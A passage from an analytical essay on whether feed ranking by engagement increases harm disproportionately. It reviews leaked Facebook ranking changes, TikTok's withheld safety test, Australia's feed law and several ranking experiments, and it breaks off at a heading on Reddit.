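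A more serious worry is that if one company can shift the views of millions of people in the same direction without their knowing, that is a problem for a democracy, whichever direction it is. But this objection is to a private owner's control over the feed, and it would apply equally if the owner ranked posts by hand. It doesn't depend on whether the feed is optimised for engagement, or how strongly. The large fall in posts from news organisations is perhaps a better candidate for a harm of ranking, at least for people who rely on X for news.

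To draw a dose-response curve for harm, researchers need an outcome for which higher values are worse, such as abuse, false beliefs or distress. A left-right political scale doesn't meet this requirement.

### What the companies have found

Companies can run these experiments on far more people than academics can, and the results that have come out favour ranking. In February 2018, a Facebook researcher all but switched off ranking for 0.05% of users, which would have been about a million people. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) reported the results from documents that former employee Frances Haugen had leaked. Engagement fell significantly, and people hid 50% more posts. They also spent more time scrolling, apparently in search of something interesting, so they saw more advertisements, and Facebook's revenue from them went up.

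Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) quotes longer passages from the report, which help explain why people were unhappy. They saw more posts from groups, and twice as many from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented on one. Facebook's normal ranking pushed such posts far down because users often complained about them.

The rise in hidden posts is better evidence than a fall in engagement would be, because hiding a post reflects what people want more directly. It is still ambiguous, because people who scroll further see more posts and would hide more even if the average post were no worse. If they saw 25% more posts, the rate of hiding per post would have risen by 20%, not 50%. Social Media Today also notes that people might adapt in time by leaving noisy groups and unfollowing pages that post too much. A short test mostly measures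 the feed before they have done so.

The increase in scrolling also conflicts with the 2020 experiment, in which people on the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time. Perhaps people search harder at first and give up later, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

The 2018 report was internal, so Facebook's researcher had no need to persuade the public. But ranking had a privileged position inside the company. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* describes a presentation from May 2018 in which an employee asked whether ranking was good and answered "Probably", adding that even asking felt "slightly blasphemous".

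Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, made a similar case in public on 10 September 2026, according to *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (Constantin, 2026). He told Australian journalists that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed, and that satisfaction drops sharply. He blamed posts from companies, brands and publishers, which he said crowd out everything else when a feed has no ranking.

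Mosseri was arguing against a law that would affect his company, and he gave an upper limit, not an average. The fall in engagement also doesn't show whether users are better or worse off. Constantin observes that Australian legislators regard high engagement as part of the harm. A large drop in satisfaction would be evidence against premise 2, but judging it would require the survey questions, the size of the drop and the length of the test. By contrast, the independent figure from Twitter shows that users only slightly preferred the ranked tweets.

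### Australia as a test

On 25 November 2026, Australia's Parliament passed the law Mosseri had objected to, which includes fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue (So, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*, 2026). Under the government's plan, platforms must notify new and existing users and let them choose whether their default feed includes personalised recommendations (Prime Minister of Australia, *My feed, My Way*, 2026). The communications minister has announced a 12-month transition (GeekRadar, *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands*, 2026).

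Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, suggests that other countries may treat Australia's change as a trial. It will involve far more people than any academic experiment and could last for years. If enough Australians opt out of algorithmic sorting, researchers might also learn how publishers and other producers respond, which they can't learn from experiments on scattered individuals.

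As it stands, though, it won't be a randomised trial, because people will choose their own feeds. The X study shows how different people who avoid ranking can be from other users. If the people who opt out turn out to be happier, they may have been happier before they opted out. Comparing Australia with other countries won't fully solve this, because the same law will also require platforms to write annual risk assessments and strengthen protections for children (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*).

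Staggering the notifications could avoid this problem. Suppose a platform sent them to a random half of its users six months before the other half. If 30% of the first group switched and nobody in the second group had yet done so, any difference in wellbeing between the groups would come from those 30%, provided that the notification itself didn't affect anyone's wellbeing. A difference of 0.03 standard deviations would then mean an effect of 0.10 on the people who switched (0.03 / 0.30). The regulator would have to arrange the staggered schedule before the notifications go out.

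### What two settings can't show

On Facebook, ranking raised time on the platform by 26% and the uncivil share of the feed by 75%. This roughly threefold difference is weak evidence for premise 3, because uncivil posts started from a very low level, where even a small increase is a large percentage.

If the 3.2% average describes the ranked feed, uncivil posts made up about 1.8% of the chronological feed. In a hypothetical third group whose ranking produced half the gain in engagement, the share would be 2.5% if harm rises in a straight line. It would be lower, say 2.0%, if harm accelerates, and higher, say 3.0%, if most of the increase comes early. The results fit all three possibilities, so they show that incivility rose with ranking but not whether the rise was steady, accelerating or slowing.

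Combining the experiments doesn't show how outcomes change as optimisation gets stronger. The experiments on Facebook in 2018, Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 involved different ranking formulas and users and measured different outcomes, and nobody has placed the rankings on a common scale of strength.

Ranking and recommendation still influence the lower of the two settings, the chronological feed. It contains accounts that a user followed partly because a recommender suggested them, and posts by people who write with the ranked feed in mind. It also selects strongly for frequent posting, since an account that posts twenty times a day gets twenty times as many places in the feed as one that posts once. An expert quoted in Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* says that Facebook's supply of posts from pages, groups and friends' comments makes sense only if something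 ranks it. A chronological feed does not penalise hyperactive accounts that seek attention.

So a chronological feed differs from a ranked feed in more than optimisation strength. It may do worse because it lets in spam and repetition, or better because it leaves out strangers' posts, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement. A better baseline would keep the platform's candidate posts, spam filters and demotion of bad sources, and put the remaining posts in random order.

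## What happened when Facebook and TikTok changed their ranking

Only a platform can change one weight or rule for millions of people and record what happens to both engagement and content. The companies' internal documents therefore come closest to showing what a real system does when it is optimised more or less strongly for engagement. Most of the public documents come from Facebook. Haugen, who also leaked the results of Facebook's chronological test, gave them to US authorities, and news organisations obtained redacted copies. What is known about TikTok comes from lawsuits and journalism.

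### "Meaningful social interactions"

By late 2017, Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less. In January 2018 the company reorganised its ranking around a new metric called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes how employees chose the metric's weights in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also ran experiments that gave some posts a few more likes or comments, and used the results to predict how much more people would post.

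Facebook gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text, 15 for an RSVP to an event, and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. It then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A comment needed only about five different words to count as significant, so a stranger's insult could earn 9 points (30 × 0.3).

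The change worked commercially, at least at first. Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that in tests from August 2018 comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved, while time on the platform declined. Metz cites an internal note from November 2019 that reported an increase in time spent looking at the News Feed. The two accounts may use different measures, since people can spend more time on the feed and less on Facebook as a whole.

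Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, after it changed its ranking, and many felt that their feeds had got worse. Publishers and political parties also began posting more negative material to suit the new formula, so the change affected what people posted as well as what Facebook showed.

Facebook mostly changed which kinds of engagement counted, rather than optimising harder for engagement overall. It gave more weight to comments and reactions and less to passive video watching. Zuckerberg said publicly that he expected time spent and some measures of engagement to fall.

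The gain in engagement also didn't last. By April 2018 optimising for MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September Facebook was mixing in more video in 11 countries. In early 2019 its ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased visits. The same weights can evidently produce different engagement gains a year apart, so a dose-response curve drawn from one year's data might not hold the next year.

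A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the company had tested the scale three times before launch, at "various strengths", on a subset of users. Those tests and the old ranking could give four points on a curve for a single formula. Facebook hasn't published the results, but if it measured hostile posts or misinformation in the tests, it may have had the data to check premise 3 in 2018.

### The angry reaction

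The best-known number in the leaked documents is the weight on the angry emoji. Facebook added five reactions alongside the like button in 2016, and *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces how their weights changed.

| Date | Weight of "angry", in likes | Weight of "love", in likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| Early 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

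Employees had warned early on that the reactions might favour controversial posts. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, toxic political posts, low-quality news and false health claims. Executives rejected proposals that year to give angry reactions less weight. A staff member later explained that the "voice of caution" had won because different weights would have meant judging some emotions better than others. According to Merrill and Oremus, the company eventually changed its mind because further research showed that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts.

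After the weight went to zero, the data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence. Users' activity on Facebook was unaffected. If that is right, Facebook had been showing people some harmful content for years without any gain in activity.

I am more confident in the direction of this result than in its attribution to the angry emoji. At the same time, Facebook also raised the weights of "love" and "sad" and stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each and which people used to game the ranking. Any of these changes could have reduced misinformation. Merrill and Oremus also give no figures for the reductions and no margin of error for "unaffected", which could mean that activity stayed the same or fell by too little to detect.

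Results from the earlier cuts would be very useful, because weights of 5, 4, 1.5 and 0 are close to what a dose-response study needs. Employees also considered a weight of 0.5 for the last step. They asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public, which suggests that the choice wasn't based only on measurements.

Critics objected to the press coverage. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out that all five reactions had the same weight, but the headline could mislead readers into thinking Facebook had singled out anger for promotion. (Techdirt says Facebook reduced the weight of "angry" alone to 4 in 2018, whereas Merrill and Oremus report that the weights stayed equal.) The Cato Institute adds that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", which gave it far more influence overall.

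The figures support the critics on the total. In 2020 Facebook counted 63 billion likes, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million "angry" reactions a week. At one point per like and five per reaction, those are worth 63 billion, 55 billion and 2.1 billion points, so anger supplied less than 2% of the points from these three sources.

But the total doesn't show how much particular posts were affected, because angry reactions are concentrated on some posts. At the average rates, a post with 1,000 likes would have about 175 "love" reactions and 7 angry ones. It would score 1,910 points with "angry" at five and 1,875 with "angry" at zero, a loss of 2%. A hypothetical post with 200 likes and 200 angry reactions would drop from 1,200 points to 200. A signal can therefore have little effect on the feed as a whole and still determine whether the angriest posts reach the top. This is also a plausible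 reason why removing the signal reduced activity so little.

### Taking the reward out of reshares

Facebook's formula also included a term called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if the model predicted that people would share it or comment on it as it travelled along a chain of reshares. The score therefore depended only partly on the viewer's own interest in the post.

Company researchers had found that misinformation, toxicity and violence were unusually common among reshared posts. Social Media Today quotes a Facebook study in which 38% of the views of link misinformation and 65% of the views of photo misinformation came after at least two reshares, compared with about 20% of the views of posts by Facebook pages in general. Halving the views that came after at least two reshares would therefore reduce misinformation disproportionately, without anyone having to decide which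 posts were false. If nothing replaced those views, link misinformation would lose 19% of its views and photo misinformation about 33%, while page posts would lose about 10%.

In early tests, weakening the downstream term for civic posts (those about politics and social issues) and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed extending it to other content. She reported in April that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". This condition was hard to meet because MSI consists largely of comments, reactions and reshares, and the proposal removed a reward for causing them. Hagey and Horwitz don't report how much the change reduced the spread of false content or how it affected engagement.

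In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

The civic and health version had an obvious gap, in that it worked only on posts that software recognised as civic or health-related. In many of the countries that Facebook considered at risk of violence, its software missed a lot of them. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal post, sets out a plan to test three controls that ignore what a post is about:

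- slowing down posts that are moving quickly along a chain of reshares;
- showing fewer posts that have already gone through two or more reshares;
- removing the downstream term for all content.

The experiment was to run for a month in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States. It would cover 4% of users, with 3% spread across the three controls and 1% in a comparison group. The team planned to measure both harm (inflammatory content and misinformation) and engagement (MSI and the number of visits), whereas most published studies don't measure both. One employee commented that the evidence on reshare depth came from the United States and asked whether it would hold elsewhere. Another replied that limits on reshare depth had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

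The released post contains only the plan, and the results don't appear to be public. They would show which control removed the most harm with the least loss of engagement, but probably not whether harm accelerates as optimisation gets stronger, because the design tests each control at only one strength.

Meta has since kept some of these changes, but others are in doubt. *To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation* notes that some platforms permanently stopped rewarding comments and shares on certain topics. It asks whether Meta's January 2025 shift towards "more speech" would undo such measures, including in countries where they were meant to prevent violence.

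Reducing the reach of a whole subject can also cause harm. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes the worry that Facebook's demotion of news and political content left people more open to misinformation, since seeing news increases knowledge and reduces false beliefs. A count of misinformation per feed wouldn't capture that harm.

### Why halving a score can fail

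Facebook often cut the scores of posts that its models classified as bad. It could halve a post's score, which was usually enough to push the post far down the feed. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that the scores had no upper limit. The average post scored in the hundreds, but a few scored as high as a billion.

The arithmetic is simple. Take 300 as a typical score.

| Original score | Score after one halving | Halvings needed to fall below 300 |
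|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 1 |
| 300,000 | 150,000 | 10 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 500,000,000 | 22 |

A post that scores a thousand times as high as its competitors still scores five hundred times as high after the penalty, so it stays at the top. Large weights may have contributed to such scores. Facebook weighted live video by as much as 600. According to an internal document, this caused several low-quality videos to spread suddenly. Facebook capped the weight at 60 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

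A company could easily miss this failure if it checked how many posts its penalties had pushed down. For example, suppose that without a penalty, 999 flagged posts would get 1,000 views each and one more would get 5 million. If halving cuts the views of the 999 by 90% but doesn't affect the other post, the penalty has worked on 99.9% of the posts, but total views of flagged posts have fallen by only 15%.

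This is a practical case of the heavy-tail problem. The safeguard works on posts with ordinary scores but fails on those with extreme scores, which matter most. It would fail more often if stronger promotion gave more posts extreme scores, so average harm could rise at an increasing rate even if each kind of post became no more harmful. An easy fix would be to cap every score at 500 before applying the penalty. This would leave a demoted post at 250, below a typical one, though it would also give all the most popular posts the same score.

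### The curve near the line

In November 2018 Zuckerberg published a note on content policy, in which he wrote that wherever Facebook draws the line on what it allows, people engage more with a post as it gets closer to that line. His graph shows engagement rising gently at first and then steeply, and people have cited it ever since as evidence that engagement favours extreme content. According to Packt Hub's summary, the note came with a plan to demote "borderline" posts, which come close to breaking Facebook's rules.

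He attributed the pattern to "our research" but published no data. The graph had no numbers on its axes, so a reader can't tell whether a borderline post gets 10% more engagement than an ordinary one or ten times as much. He also didn't explain how Facebook had measured a post's distance from the line. If the graph showed total engagement rather than engagement per view, some of the rise would have come from Facebook's own ranking, which gives more views to posts that it expects to do well.

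If the curve is accurate, it supports premise 2, because a system that selects for engagement will favour posts near the line, provided that people write enough of them. It doesn't support premise 3, and read literally it suggests the opposite. Suppose a harmless post gets 100 units of engagement, a post halfway to the line gets 110 and a post at the line gets 200. The first 10 extra units correspond to moving half the distance to the line, and the next 90 to moving the other half. Each further unit of engagement therefore comes with a smaller move towards the line than the one before.

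Premise 3 could still be true if damage rises even more steeply than engagement near the line. It might, since a barely veiled threat can do far more damage than a rude joke, but showing that it does would require evidence about damage, which the graph doesn't include.

### TikTok's withheld change

In 2021 TikTok developed a change to stop its recommendations from filling a person's feed with repetitive content on subjects such as loneliness or extreme dieting. That December it announced that it was testing ways to interrupt such patterns. By early 2022 it had given the change to 90% of its US users and kept the other 10%, about 15 million people, on the old version as a comparison group. TikTok did not announce this split, which Carville (2026) reports in *TikTok Withheld a Safety Feature From Millions*, an investigation for Bloomberg Businessweek.

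Carville's account is based on a confidential review that TikTok staff wrote in March 2023 and that remains under court seal. The reviewers described the decision as a "delicate balance" between safety and the ability to measure the effect on daily active users and other "core metrics". TikTok told Bloomberg that the test was a routine check of whether safety changes worked as intended. The two accounts are compatible, since a comparison group would serve both purposes.

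The group included a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide in February 2022, within weeks of his account being assigned to it. TikTok reviewed the videos it had shown him in his last two weeks and found that 73% had themes such as mental health struggles or sadness over relationships but didn't break its rules, while almost 10% broke them. We can't tell from one person's history what would have happened with the change switched on. TikTok has told Congress that it doesn't believe use of the platform has caused suicides. A judge dismissed the family's lawsuit, ruling that US law shields platforms from this kind of liability, and an appeal is pending.

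The reviewers recommended shrinking the comparison group to less than 1% of users and keeping people in it for seven days instead of six months or a year. A former trust and safety team leader told Bloomberg that such tests are common, but that this one was much too large and should have excluded minors and dangerous content.

Statistically, he is right about size. If the other group is far larger, a comparison group of about 80,000 people gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.01 standard deviations, which is a tiny effect. TikTok's group was almost 200 times that size. Rare outcomes need larger groups, but detecting a 10% change in something that happens to one user in a thousand would still take only roughly 800,000 people, about a twentieth of the number TikTok used. However, a week-long test may be too short for repetitive content to build up or for its effects to appear.

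New York's attorney general, Letitia James, added the experiment to an existing lawsuit against TikTok. According to Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026), the amended complaint alleges that TikTok made the product "less safe by design" for people in the comparison group. In a court filing, TikTok confirmed that some users in its tests may keep "the original experience", but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them.

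The complaint, which a judge unsealed in October, also describes a second set of tests, from 2023. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Jones, 2026) reports that TikTok allegedly gave thousands of people who tried to reset their recommendations a tool that did nothing. It then compared them with a second group on time spent in the app and the effect on advertising revenue. A product manager had objected that a placebo "completely conflicts" with a feature meant to give users control. These are allegations, and TikTok has broadly denied New York's claims. It settled a similar case with Alabama in September for up to $300 million.

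None of the published accounts includes a measured result from the withheld change. On 19 August 2026, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to TikTok requesting the complete results by 1 September, including any differences in harmful repetitive content between the groups and every engagement metric that TikTok used (U.S. Senate, 2026). No results appear to have become public since.

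The case shows that TikTok was willing to leave a known risk in place to measure a trade-off, but it doesn't show how large the trade-off was. The change might have removed most of the repetitive content without reducing viewing, or removed very little of it and reduced viewing a lot. TikTok presumably knows which, since it had at least half a year of data on millions of people.

One TikTok figure became public through badly redacted court papers, but it concerns a time limit rather than ranking. OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024) reports that a prompt set by default at 60 minutes cut average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a fall of 1.4%. A small loss of engagement can therefore mean that a safety feature has little effect.

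### How steep the trade-off is

If Facebook really did reduce misinformation without losing any activity, then the last bit of weight its ranking gave to angry reactions caused some harm and added no engagement. That would suggest that harm rises faster than engagement as optimisation gets stronger, and there is a general reason to expect something similar.

Suppose a company raises a weight until engagement stops increasing. The engagement curve is almost flat near its peak, so a small cut in the weight barely reduces engagement. There is no particular reason for harm to peak at the same weight, so the cut still reduces harm. In this made-up example, harm rises by the same amount with every step in the weight, and engagement peaks at a weight of 5.

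| Weight | Engagement gain | Harm | Extra harm per extra unit of engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 21 | 6 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 25 | 10 | 2.00 |

The last unit of engagement adds nine times as much harm as each of the first nine. Premise 3 is therefore true here, and a weight close to the best one for engagement and a harm that is still rising are enough to make it true. But the ratio is large because the gain in engagement is nearly zero, so it doesn't show that total harm is large or rising sharply.

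Facebook's case may not have worked this way. Its employees chose the weight of 5 from surveys, experiments and judgement, and the angry reaction may not have added to overall activity at any weight. If so, removing it corrected a mistake in the formula, and we can learn little from the result about how harm grows when a company optimises a sound formula harder. Results for the weights of 5, 4 and 1.5 could distinguish the two explanations. Activity that rose with the weight at first and then levelled off would favour the flat-top explanation.

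The fixes that reached users are also a biased sample for judging how much engagement is lost by reducing harm. Zuckerberg was willing to extend the reshare change only if it didn't materially reduce MSI. If Facebook applied that rule widely, it launched the fixes that reduced engagement little and shelved those that reduced it more, so the loss would look small whatever the typical trade-off was. Stronger measures do seem to reduce engagement. When Meta removed all reshared posts for volunteers in its 2020 election study, clicks and reactions fell along with exposure to untrustworthy sources. Hiding toxic posts in the browser-extension experiment reduced time on Facebook by 9%.

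The public record was narrowed further at several stages. Haugen chose what to copy, and reporters chose what to quote. Gizmodo, which has released many of the files, first worked with outside experts to review and redact them. Cameron and colleagues, who compiled Gizmodo's directory, list three notes from a series on the MSI metric and say they left out two others because those contained sensitive company information. People looking for wrongdoing will tend to pick out the alarming memos, and Meta has had little reason to publish the rest. A fairer sample would cover every ranking change that Facebook tested in a given year, including those it rejected, with the effect of each on harm and engagement.

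## Experiments that vary the dose

Testing premise 3, that harm rises faster than engagement, requires comparing at least three settings of a ranking system. Seven studies come closer to this than the comparisons of ranked and chronological feeds do. Only one of the seven, and no experiment on social media feeds, has results that clearly distinguish a curve from a straight line. That study, an experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, found a straight line.

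### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) ran the closest thing to a graded experiment on a real feed, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The detailed figures here come from the 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*.

The researchers studied 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer in the summer of 2024. A browser extension intercepted each person's "For You" feed and sent the political posts to a language model, which checked them for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to working with the other side. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes. Such posts normally made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

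After three days without changes, the researchers ran two experiments side by side for a week, each with its own control group. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and in the other it added hostile posts. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees in a survey afterwards and in short questions in the feed. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

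| Outcome | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth, survey afterwards | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth, questions in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, questions in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |

Piccardi and colleagues describe the changes in warmth as symmetric, and they are about the same size, but the doses were very different. Scientific American describes the posts as "significantly" down-ranked or "slightly" up-ranked. On average, a participant saw about 15 fewer hostile posts a day in the first experiment and about 4 more in the second. If warmth changed in proportion to the dose, the first result would imply a loss of about 0.5 degrees in the second experiment (2.11 × 23.1 / 91.2). The measured loss was nearly five times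 as large.

Warmth changed by 0.23 degrees for each 10% cut in hostile posts and by 1.07 degrees for each 10% increase. These estimates suggest that harm accelerates as exposure rises, but their confidence intervals are wide (0.02 to 0.45 and 0.07 to 2.07, respectively). If the true relationship were linear, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine.

The added posts were probably also more hostile than those the extension moved down. It moved down every post that met the threshold, but drew the added posts from the 100 highest-scoring ones that X had recently recommended to other participants of the same party. If a post with seven hostile attitudes does more harm than a post with four, counting posts understates the upward dose, and the relation between dose and harm might be linear after all.

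A larger study could settle part of this. It would need about 3,800 participants to have an 80% chance of confirming a bend as sharp as the estimated one, at the 5% significance level. If the bend is milder, with each added post having twice the effect of each removed one, a study with the same doses would need about 50,000 participants, mainly because a 23% increase is too small to give a precise estimate of its effect. With a 91% increase, about 5,300 would be enough.

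An experiment could remove 30%, 60% and 90% of hostile posts from the feeds of three different groups. Nearly doubling the number of hostile posts people see would be hard to justify ethically.

### Harm per unit of engagement

Premise 3 compares harm with engagement, not with the number of hostile posts. The extension also recorded likes, so we can try to make that comparison. The two experiments cover two steps, from a feed with few hostile posts to X's normal feed, and from the normal feed to one with extra hostile posts. In the next table, harm is the loss of warmth in the survey afterwards, and engagement is the percentage of viewed posts that people liked, adjusted for how often they liked posts before the experiment.

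| Step | Warmth lost (degrees) | Change in posts liked (percentage points) | Warmth lost per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few hostile posts to normal feed | 2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | +0.29 (−0.4 to +1.0) | 7.3 |
| Normal feed to extra hostile posts | 2.48 (0.17 to 4.79) | +0.14 (−0.9 to +1.2) | 17.7 |

The ratio more than doubles, as premise 3 predicts, but this is almost worthless as evidence. Either true change in likes could be zero or negative. Dividing by a number that might be zero can give almost any value, so neither ratio has a finite 95% confidence interval.

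If the estimates were exactly right, an experiment would need very roughly 100,000 to 200,000 participants for an 80% chance of showing that the second ratio is higher. Payments to participants alone would cost $2 million to $4 million at the $20 that Piccardi and colleagues paid each person who finished. This would be a small test for a platform, since Facebook's 2018 trial of an almost unranked feed covered about a million people.

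The answer also depends on which kind of engagement we count. People shown fewer hostile posts spent 42.2 minutes a day on X, compared with 46.8 in their control group. People shown extra hostile posts also spent less time than their control group, at 41.3 minutes compared with 44.4. Neither difference was statistically significant, but taken at face value, adding hostile posts increases harm and reduces time spent on X.

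Adding hostile posts also differs from optimising harder for engagement. Before the changes began, participants liked 4.6% of the hostile posts they saw, compared with 5.2% of other political posts, and they reposted the hostile ones slightly less often. A system that ranked political posts by predicted likes might not favour hostile ones. The experiment is good evidence that hostile posts affect people who see them, but it doesn't show how many more such posts a system would select if it were optimised harder for engagement.

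### Five alternative rankings on three platforms

A larger experiment tested several rankings at once. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of volunteers in the United States from September 2024 to February 2025. Their sample was 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week. They randomly assigned each person to the platforms' normal rankings or to one of five alternatives:

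- moving up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, which the researchers call "bridging";
- doing the same while also moving down insults, moral outrage and similar content;
- replacing some political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans;
- replacing political posts with ones that a language model expected both sides to find valuable;
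- adding news from 95 credible sources with a range of political leanings.

On average, the five new rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own side, which not everyone would count as an improvement. The effect is tiny, but the extension worked only on computers, so participants still saw the normal feeds on their phones.

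Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.20, but time on X rose by 0.32. If X had already been choosing posts to maximise time on the site, any change should have reduced that time. Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume every platform has already found the best trade-off between its own interests and society's. On X, less polarisation may have come with more engagement, in which case the last bit of harm did not benefit the company, much as Facebook found with the angry reaction.

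Another possible explanation is that the extension changed all three feeds at once, and people who found Facebook and Reddit less absorbing moved some of their time to X. If the three figures describe broadly the same users, total time fell by a quarter of a minute a day. Because the feeds changed together, we also can't divide the fall in polarisation between the platforms or calculate harm per minute for each one.

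The experiment had six settings including the control, but they don't lie along one scale of optimisation strength. For example, adding news isn't a stronger or weaker version of moving up compassionate comments. Only the two bridging rankings come close to being doses of one treatment. The first gave bad qualities no weight, and the second subtracted half the scores for toxicity and for alienating kinds of persuasion. The first had no statistically significant effect on polarisation and the second reduced it by 0.042 standard deviations, but with only about 1,300 to 1,400 people in each group, the difference between them wasn't statistically significant. A third version that subtracted the full scores would have given three doses.

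The results also make it harder to treat harm as one quantity. Polarisation fell, but people rated their experiences on the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of questions about meaningful connections, useful information and upsetting content. The added news and the posts challenging stereotypes caused most of this decline, and the news ranking had also reduced polarisation the most. As the amount of added news increases, polarisation might therefore fall while people's experiences get worse.

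### Three feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers can control the whole ranking formula. William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans and assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. The first feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and the second showed them in chronological order. The third also used engagement predictions but penalised toxic posts, favoured constructive ones and limited accounts that posted more than five times a day.

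According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. People who used the engagement feed thought the parties were more hostile to each other, but their posting, liking and sharing didn't change significantly. After the election, people with a third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did.

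This further supports premise 2, since the researchers knew exactly what each feed rewarded. But the design compares three different formulas rather than three strengths of one formula. The rise from 37% to nearly 80% happened over time while the dose stayed the same, so it is not a dose-response curve. If a company had strengthened its ranking in the week of the election, it could easily have mistaken the effect of political events for the effect of stronger optimisation. Each dose therefore needs its own randomly chosen group over the same period.

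The experiment was also poorly suited to measuring engagement. Participants were instructed to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week, according to the supplement to the published study, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026). These rules kept people in the study, but they also kept up the activity of anyone who might otherwise have lost interest in a dull feed. A follow-up could use the same software to test four or five levels of the penalty for toxic posts, and let participants use the feed as much or as little as they liked.

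### Better predictions on Spotify

The cleanest test of optimisation strength is a Spotify podcast experiment. In April and May 2019, Spotify showed a row of ten suggestions, labelled "Podcasts to Try", to 852,937 paying users who had never listened to a podcast on the service. Half of the randomly assigned groups got the most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country. The other half got suggestions from a neural network that used their music listening to predict which podcasts they would follow. Both lists had the same purpose, length and position on the screen, so they differed mainly in the quality of the predictions.

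*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) found that personalised suggestions increased podcast streams by 28.9% and reduced the variety of categories that the average listener streamed by 11.5%. Listeners' choices also became less similar to one another.

The recommendations clearly increased engagement by a large amount, but it is doubtful that they harmed users. Someone who discovers two good history podcasts and ignores the rest listens to a narrower range but may be perfectly happy. Holtz and colleagues didn't study whether the recommendations made users better off. They cite other Spotify research in which people with more varied listening were less likely to leave, so a loss of variety may eventually lead some users to leave. The effects faded quickly once the experiment ended, unlike on X, where people kept following accounts they found through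 ranking.

The experiment had only two settings, but Spotify could have divided the same users into four groups of over 200,000 and given them lists with none, three, seven or ten personalised suggestions. That would have tested whether the effect of each additional suggestion changes as the number grows.

### Trading engagement for credible news on Reddit

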